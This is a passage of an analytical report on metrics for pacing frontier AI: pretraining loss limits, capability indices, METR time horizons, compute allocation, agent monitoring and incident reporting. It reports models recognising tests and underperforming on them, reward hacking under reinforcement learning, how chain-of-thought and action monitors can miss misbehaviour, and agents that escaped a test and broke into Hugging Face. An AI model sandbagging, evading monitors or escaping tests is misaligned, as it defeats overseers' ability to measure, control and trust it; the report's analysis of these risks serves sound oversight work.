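where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, its loss is 0.73 and its perplexity is 2.07. On average it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

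OpenAI's published figures come from code that it keeps out of training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls them perplexity scores that fell from about 0.99 to under 0.8, but this cannot be right. Perplexity never falls below 1, the score of a model that predicts every token with certainty. The figures are losses, or logarithms of perplexity, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains. With natural logarithms, the convention in machine learning, they convert as follows:

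| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| Models that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

(With logarithms to base 2, the perplexities for 0.99 and 0.76 would be 1.99 and 1.69.) Small differences per token multiply over a passage. A fall of 0.23 per token means that, on a typical passage of 100 tokens, the later model assigns the correct text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

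### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, eight days before Altman and Brockman made their offer, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a metric that developers could compare and use as the basis for shared safety standards. His premise is that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. A test of a particular skill cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to test, and it stops being informative once models get everything right. Perplexity has neither problem, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

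Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects some of the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

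There may be little time to negotiate the first limit. OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's window. Cotra and Denain calculated a recent rate of 0.156 a year for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At that rate, OpenAI would gain 0.032 in about two and a half months, compared with seventeen months at the 2022 to 2025 rate.

The recent rate is between four and ten times the old one, depending on how METR fits the trend. Some of the contrast may come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so uncorrected scores would hide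 some of the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

Like Altman and Brockman, Pachocki left open where the first limit should be, and nobody has a good method for choosing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Someone proposing a limit of 0.7 can point to the pattern so far but cannot show that 0.72 is safe. Deciding when to lift a limit is just as hard. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is.

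### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on loss alone. His main objection is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning. To show what this leaves out, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives the pairs:

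| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which is far more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

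The gap is even clearer over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models' scores on the public index rose from about 126 to 152 in that time, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it.

In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR's researchers. Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and getting better at this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better reasoning at first and mostly from better pretraining later, the index could rise steadily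 throughout. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both mismatches.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss could achieve, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the progress would have continued with loss held fixed (95% interval 35% to 75%).

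If this carried over to the frontier, the limit would cut the pace roughly in half at best, which would still be a large effect for a single rule. Ivanov is unsure that it does carry over. These developers were free to improve pretraining, but under a limit they would move staff and compute to whatever remained unrestricted, so more than half the progress might continue.

### Comparing and manipulating loss

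In the latest published figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Each company tested its models on its own code, and the two companies' models split text into tokens differently, so these figures do not show that Claude is three times better at prediction.

Suppose two equally good models each assign a line of code a total loss of 12. One model's tokenizer splits the line into 16 tokens, for a loss of 0.75 per token, and the other's splits it into 24, for a loss of 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit on loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. In principle it is, if everyone uses the same text and divides the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

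The text would have to be new, or developers could train on it. Ivanov used text that appeared after all the models he tested had finished training, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and got much the same result with code, web pages and other text. That partly answers another of Ord's worries, that OpenAI's scores fell because its recent models trained on more code. An independent body could commission new text for each test and keep it secret until the test. Developers would learn nothing about each other's code, and testers would need access to a base model but not to the method used to train it.

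Manipulation is a harder problem. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to control it, and a limit on loss gives developers a reason to make their models look worse. 机器之心 lists ways to do this that Kaplan identified. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the end of pretraining, train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model knows. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so a bad score would not hurt sales.

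A developer could hide almost eight months of progress, at OpenAI's recent rate, by making its model assign a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰ to one correct token in every thousand. The formula implies that this would raise the measured loss by about 0.1. In Ivanov's simpler example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, provided nobody deliberately sabotages a particular test. That is a fair defence of loss as a research tool, since researchers have no reason to sabotage their own measurements, but a company about to hit a limit might have one. Inspectors could catch crude tricks by looking at where the model's errors fall, but a slightly different training schedule would be harder to judge because it can have honest reasons.

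### Whether a limit on loss would make models more dangerous

Kaplan's most serious warning is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a small, cheap base model and train it intensively on tasks, or move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where it wouldn't count towards the limit. The Rupture Brief quotes him as writing, "That may be a more dangerous path." Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning. If the scoring in one of them has a flaw, intensive training can teach the model to exploit it.

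He offers some evidence from four Claude models that went through the later stage of training at about the same time. Those with stronger pretraining did better in an automated audit that scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in order from the smallest base model to the largest.

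Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weaker than the neat ordering suggests. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so its result may partly reflect a greater ability to behave well during an audit. The models compared also differ in their base model, whereas Kaplan's fear is about the amount of reinforcement learning. A more direct test would train copies of one base model with reinforcement learning for different lengths of time and audit each.

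Pachocki's side can also point to a danger. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this and replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. He may be right, but even a more intelligent monitor may not be able to detect reasoning that the other model never wrote down. Neither company has shown which danger is larger. Kaplan has shown that a limit on loss needs to be paired with one that covers reinforcement learning.

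### Combined capability indices

Such a companion would have to measure the finished model. Any single test does this only within a narrow range, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests together with a model borrowed from the scoring of school exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the capability of the AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to compare two AI models that have no test in common, as long as results from other models link their tests. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

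The formula also shows why a test becomes less useful as models improve. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%. The same ten-point gap in capability makes much less difference near the top of the scale, where a model at 190 should score 98.2% and one at 200 should score 99.3%. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, as can happen, that difference disappears. Someone therefore has to keep writing harder tests, and the index for the most capable models depends on the few that are still hard enough.

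On Anthropic's version, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the three-point gap between Fable and Astra may mean very little. Anthropic also has an unreleased model from November that scores 186.3. It is the strongest model in use inside the company, so a limit that applied only at release would come too late.

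Even with equal settings, the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, the leader on its public index at the end of 2025, was 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so that interval spans about five months of progress. An agreement would have to state whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range. Using the top of the range is safer, and it would also give developers a reason to help make testing more precise.

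Kaplan argues that developers would find an index harder to manipulate than loss, because to score badly they would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is mostly convincing, but a model that recognises a test can also do worse on it than it does for customers, and Fable 5.2 shows that models are getting better at recognising tests. Developers have long had a reason to inflate their scores, and the usual precautions against cheating are designed to catch that. Under a limit, developers would want low scores, which those precautions are not designed to catch.

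An index also averages over abilities. Two models that score 175 might differ greatly in how well they can attack a network or design a pathogen, so a limit on the index would need separate tests for the most dangerous skills.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is in units that a legislator can understand. METR has skilled people attempt a large set of tasks and records how long each takes them. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve:

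chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With *h* at 8 hours and β at 0.7, a model would complete about 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. These lengths are the time a person needs, and the model may finish the same tasks in minutes.

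Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon, in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes. At that rate, a leading model's horizon would reach about 31 hours fifteen months later, in November 2026. This projection is laborious to check because one task of that length takes a person most of a working week, and METR needs many such tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

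METR's November update included longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where success depended on judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's researchers considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of the original tasks had answers that a program could check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these.

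The writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes the famous chart misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress. A limit expressed in hours could therefore take effect that much too early or too late, depending on which kind of task its drafters had in mind.

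The right kind of measurement depends on the danger. Research involves a lot of judgment, so the companies' internal figures are a better guide to how soon AI could take over AI research. An attacker breaking into a network can see whether the attack has worked, much like a model solving one of METR's original tasks, so the longer horizon may be the realistic one for cyberattacks.

### Combining the measures

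Kaplan's alternative would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, with a waiting period after training to give them time. Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements", so the two are closer than they appear in the exchange, but they disagree about which measure should be grounds for stopping a developer.

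One possible answer, based on the earlier figures, is to use loss as a trigger for closer testing and the index score as a limit. Suppose the trigger is a loss of 0.89 and the limit is a score of 145. GPT-4.5 would get the extra tests and could then be sold, because its score is 137. O3 would not trigger the early warning, but its score of 149 would exceed the limit. A developer that manipulated its loss would avoid only the warning and would still have to pass the tests on the finished model.

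Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on finished models, because developers would keep discovering better methods while they waited, and capabilities could jump when the limit rose or somebody stole the methods. He prefers caps on compute. His objection is a good reason to restrict research compute as well, if inspectors can track the chips. It does little to justify leaving finished models unmeasured, because a company under a compute cap can still build something dangerous.

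Evaluators could report most of these results to a regulator without publishing them. This matters if rivals who know each other's capabilities take fewer precautions, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests they may. The table shows how each candidate does on the five tests.

| Measure | Tracks danger | Comparable | Hard to manipulate | Known early | Checkable without secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
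| Compute of one training run | Weakly, and less each year | Yes, with common counting rules | Partly; distillation is a loophole | Yes, before training | Mostly, from the hardware |
| Total compute spent on capabilities | Indirectly, through the pace of research | Yes, if developers agree on what counts | Depends on the definition | Yes, as a budget | Partly; inspectors must know what projects are for |
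| Pretraining loss | Partly; omits reinforcement learning | Only on shared text, adjusted for tokenizers | No | Yes, before reinforcement learning | Yes, with access to the base model and fresh text |
| Combined index | Well for general ability, poorly for particular dangers | Yes, with the same tests and settings | Mostly, unless models underperform on tests | No, only after training | Yes, with access to the finished model |
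| Time horizon | Well for tasks with a clear result, poorly for judgment | Yes, on the same tasks | Mostly, unless models underperform on tests | No, only after training | Yes, with access to the finished model |

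## Measuring oversight and cooperation

Two developers could train models with identical capability scores while one checks everything its agents do and the other checks nothing. Anyone running an agreement between them would want to know how much each developer checks and whether it is doing what it agreed to.

Effort measures count what a party puts in, such as staff or money for safety. Compliance measures compare what it did with what it promised. Outcome measures count what happened as a result, such as break-ins by escaped agents. A developer can spend heavily on safety, run every test it promised and still lose control of its agents because the tests were poor. It is also possible for a careless developer to avoid incidents for a year through luck. Outcomes are the best evidence of whether precautions work, but that evidence comes too late if the outcome is a catastrophe.

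### How the Montreal Protocol counts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals, has had measures of effort, compliance and outcome for decades. Its unit is the tonne weighted by ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of a chemical does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. CFC-11 and CFC-12 count as 1, CFC-113 as 0.8, and halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, as 10. The treaty limits each state's production and its consumption, which it defines as

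consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a state makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, imports 500 tonnes of CFC-113 and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-12. The Montreal Protocol weights CFC-12 at 1 and CFC-113 at 0.8, so the state's consumption is 1,000 + 400 − 300, or 1,100 weighted tonnes. Officials can calculate this from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators. One state's exports are also another's imports, so a false figure tends to leave a mismatch in the records. The treaty adds up chemicals only within groups, so a state can't offset extra halons by cutting CFCs.

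Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten more years to comply. Richer states set up a fund in 1990 that has since provided about $4 billion to help pay for switching to other chemicals. From 1993, a state could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating its consumption, so those exports counted against its allowance.

Scientists can independently check states' reports on CFC-11 by measuring the atmosphere, without entering a factory. By 2010 states were reporting almost no production of the chemical, but in 2018 Montzka and colleagues found in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. A year later Rigby and colleagues traced about half the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. Emissions then fell again.

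AI shares some of these advantages. Only a few companies train frontier models, and negotiators could easily copy the later deadlines. But AI has no common unit of danger, because nobody knows how much risk a given amount of compute adds. The consumption formula also fails for models, since a company that sends a model's weights abroad still has the model. The formula works better for chips, because each chip can only be in one place at a time, although a developer can rent chips in another country without importing any.

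Poorer states have no comparable fund for AI safety. In its 2025 report, the World Internet Conference could cite only a UN paper on voluntary ways to finance their training and institutions. AI also has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which outsiders can sample. A data centre's power use and heat don't show them what it is computing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

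### How much of the research AI leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released three sets of figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with methods that other developers could adopt. One is an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL3 people and AI collaborate, while at AL4 the AI leads, doing most of a task from general instructions under a person's supervision.

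IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's level of involvement. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or above, and none as fully autonomous.

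The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, writes that outside verification would need a method shared by all developers and a check on the grading by a third party or another company's model.

The index also doesn't measure how fast the research is going. Suppose tasks led by Claude now go ten times as fast and everything else goes at its old speed. If the percentages are shares of the time the work used to take, the research would take 0.74 + 0.026 of that time, making it about 1.3 times as fast. If the 64% of work done in collaboration also went twice as fast, the research would be 2.2 times as fast.

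METR spent 11 weeks between August and October trying to measure directly how fast AI models were improving, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

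Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

Even with good access, evaluators can disagree with a company about whether it has reached one of its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

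### How closely anyone watches the agents

About 30,000 agents were working at once on just one of Anthropic's internal platforms in August. Anthropic reported that its monitoring programs covered 100% of agents' actions. One program checks an action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff review the 50 or so most serious.

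A person therefore sees about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. That may be enough if the program reliably puts the worst cases at the top, but Anthropic's figures do not show whether it does.

The blocking rate is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitor missed. In a billion decisions, it comes to about 21,000 blocked actions. Even if all of them were dangerous, the rate would be the same whether the agents attempted 21,000 dangerous actions and the monitor caught every one, or they attempted 105,000 and it missed four in five.

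A better measure is how often the monitor catches misbehaviour that testers have planted. If it caught 40 of 50 planted cases, the 21,000 blocked actions would suggest about 26,000 real attempts, of which about 5,000 got through. Real misbehaviour may be harder to recognise than the planted kind, so more could have got through. Park therefore says Anthropic would need to add its detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts by outsiders to get past the monitors.

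### Where the compute goes

Anthropic calculated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and 12% of the compute used for research led by AI. According to IT之家, the company cautions that these figures exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety filters. The company also notes that safety research tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute need not mean a small effort.

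Safety's share of research compute can also stay constant while the race speeds up. If a company doubles its research compute from 100 units to 200 and keeps safety at 6%, safety gains 6 units and other research gains 94. An agreement to slow down would therefore need data on amounts as well as percentages, covering more than a single week.

Anthropic argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every use of their chips, sort the uses by purpose and regularly publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside audit. Companies would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that they had classified as not advancing capabilities, so that readers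 could judge whether they had classified them honestly.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They consider the basic version of their scheme too easy to cheat, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. That would be accurate enough to detect a cut of this size, but might be too crude to show whether a company had raised its safety research from 6% to 8%.

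### Grades for companies

Other organisations score developers from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two areas, one of which, existential safety, covers preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

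| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The overall grade is a plain average of the six areas, so openness can make up for weak preparation. Anthropic received a C+ overall, helped by a B+ for sharing information, although its preparations for very powerful AI earned a D+. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Answering a survey is a reasonable sign of openness, but a company could reject that prohibition and still take good care of its models.

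The institute relies mostly on public information and acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

A relatively good grade does not rule out serious danger. Counting a company's tests, for example, does not show how securely it runs them. On evidence gathered up to 3 June, OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad set of tests. The following month, its agents escaped from one of those tests and broke into Hugging Face.

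The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a durable one in place. These changes also make compliance harder to measure, because a company can replace a strict promise with a loose one, keep the loose one, and have a perfect record. Any compliance score should therefore keep tracking the original promise and show when the company changed it.

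### Scores for countries

The AGILE Index, developed by a team under the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi, is based on the principle that a country's AI governance should keep up with its AI development. It scores countries on how developed their AI is, the conditions for governing it, their laws and other instruments, and how well these work. The first edition, in 2024, covered 14 countries. According to the summary *Zeng et al. 2025 — AGILE Index 2025*, the 2025 edition covers 40, with 43 indicators.

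*Country Typology for AI Governance* lists the United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the edition's "all-round leaders", which score well on all four. The United States and China, the two countries at the centre of the AI race, are therefore among the highest scorers. France, South Korea and Canada have strong governance but less developed AI.

A country can govern AI better than another and still be more dangerous to its neighbours. Suppose one country's AI industry creates 100 units of risk and good governance removes 60% of them, leaving 40. Another country's small industry creates 5 units and weak governance removes 10%, leaving 4.5. The first country deserves the better governance score, but its remaining risk is almost nine times as large. Giving it a high score for AI development too would widen the gap between the two countries' scores without making anyone safer.

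Zeng also sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel and co-led the World Internet Conference's 2025 report, so any agreement among these assessments is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. The Global Centre on AI Governance publishes another country index. Its July edition found a widening gap between countries that turn their commitments on responsible AI into enforceable rules and the rest, according to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026).

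### Incidents and the time it takes to report them

Incident counts are the closest thing AI has to an outcome measure. The World Internet Conference cites an increase from about 400 recorded incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, using data the OECD gathers from news coverage. Far more people were using AI by 2024, and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the increase does not necessarily mean that AI became twenty times as dangerous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported incidents are still rising and that developers became less open about their models in 2025.

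Delays are easier to interpret than totals. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff took up to 54 days to record the break-in. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the Australian government, and the news took nine more to reach the prime minister's office. Each delay has a different remedy: better monitoring for the first, a reporting deadline for the second and a proper contact point for the third.

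Reporting laws mostly address the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that looks less carefully may never discover an incident, so it would never face a deadline. Average reporting delays have the same flaw because they leave out incidents that nobody reports.

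Victims can partly check developers' reporting, as Hugging Face did by disclosing its break-in first. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, victims independently report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported half of the incidents known to victims. If they also reported half of the incidents that victims missed, there were about 60 in total, 20 of which are on neither list. This estimate would be too low if both sides tend to miss the same incidents, such as data thefts that leave no obvious trace.

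### What a measure of coordination would contain

A measure of coordination has to cover companies and states together. It could start with these figures:

| Figure | What it would track | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier compute held by developers in the agreement | How much of the field has joined | Hidden data centres drop out of the total |
| Share of frontier models that outsiders test before the company uses them | Compliance with a testing rule | Brief and thorough tests count the same |
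| Time from an incident to a report, split into its stages | Detection, reporting and official response | Undetected incidents are missing |
| Share of known incidents that victims report first | How well developers watch their own agents | Victims may not notice or may stay silent |
| Time governments take to answer a test message on an incident channel | Whether the channel works | A real crisis may go worse than a drill |

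Measuring coverage accurately requires knowing the total amount of compute. If members hold 90 of the 100 known units, measured coverage is 90%, but if non-members hold another 50 hidden units, actual coverage is 60%.

The record of outside testing should show how long testers had, what they could see and whether they could publish their findings. The weeks METR spent at Anthropic would count for more than a brief test of a public chatbot, but for less than an assessment whose evidence everyone could read. The record should also include companies' financial and other ties to their evaluators, which the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about.

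Officials will be tempted to combine these figures into one score. Suppose an agreement covers five developers, and inspectors rate each one's compliance out of 100. Four of the developers have 15% of the frontier compute each, and the fifth has 40%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four smaller developers | 95 | 100 |
| The largest developer | 10 | 0 |
| Simple average | 78 | 80 |
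| Average weighted by compute | 61 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 0 |

The simple average rises in the year when the largest developer stops complying altogether. The compute-weighted average falls, but only by one point, which would hardly alarm anyone. Only the lowest score shows the problem clearly, and it would be just as low if the company that stopped complying were tiny and far behind the frontier.

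Averages are especially unsuitable in an assurance game, because a single racer may be enough to make the others stop cooperating. Developers need to know who is defecting and how close that developer is to the frontier. The Montreal Protocol gives each state its own limit, so a state that exceeds it is in breach even if the world's total is falling. An AI agreement could likewise publish each developer's results separately, along with an estimate of the compute held by the largest developer that has refused to join.

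## Bodies that assess the science for all governments

Governments that received figures like these would still have to interpret them, including how dangerous a given score is and how sure anyone can be. Most have too few specialists to do this, and none would accept a rival's interpretation without checking it. Scientific assessment reviews existing research and tells governments what experts agree on, what they dispute and what nobody knows. It differs from both research and rule-making. A researcher might measure how often AI agents deceive their supervisors, an assessor would compare fifty such measurements, and a legislator would decide whether to restrict the agents.

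### Why findings can come before rules

A state gives up very little by accepting a scientific finding. The American and Chinese governments could both accept that AI agents sometimes hide what they do, and neither would have to let in inspectors or slow down its companies.

Shared findings can also change what each government wants. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone is worth 5, slowing together 4, racing together 2 and slowing alone 0. Suppose both governments accept an assessment's finding that racing by either side carries a 40% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average and racing together 1.2, while slowing together is still worth 4. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each government does better by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than about 55% likely to do the same.

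This works only if both governments believe the finding and each knows the other does. If Washington accepts it and Beijing dismisses it, Beijing still expects 5 from racing alone. A joint assessment therefore has an advantage over two national ones, even if all three reach the same conclusion. But it could make an agreement less likely if the experts found the danger was smaller than governments had feared.

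### How the climate panel works

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988 and has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of each report, then they and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, elected by the governments, selects nominees based on expertise and a balance of regions and backgrounds. For the current cycle, it chose 664 authors from 3,771 nominees.

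Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through a short summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can block a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

Governments find it hard to reject a text they approved themselves. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice could treat the IPCC's reports as the best available science because the states before it agreed that they were. But approval doesn't guarantee lasting support. In January 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

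Governments can also use the procedure to remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they edited one summary to remove figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the figures stayed in the full report. The procedure is slow as well. A whole cycle takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

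### The UN's panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a faster body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Military AI is outside their mandate. The Panel depends partly on voluntary contributions, which the Assembly requires to be public. The listed donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

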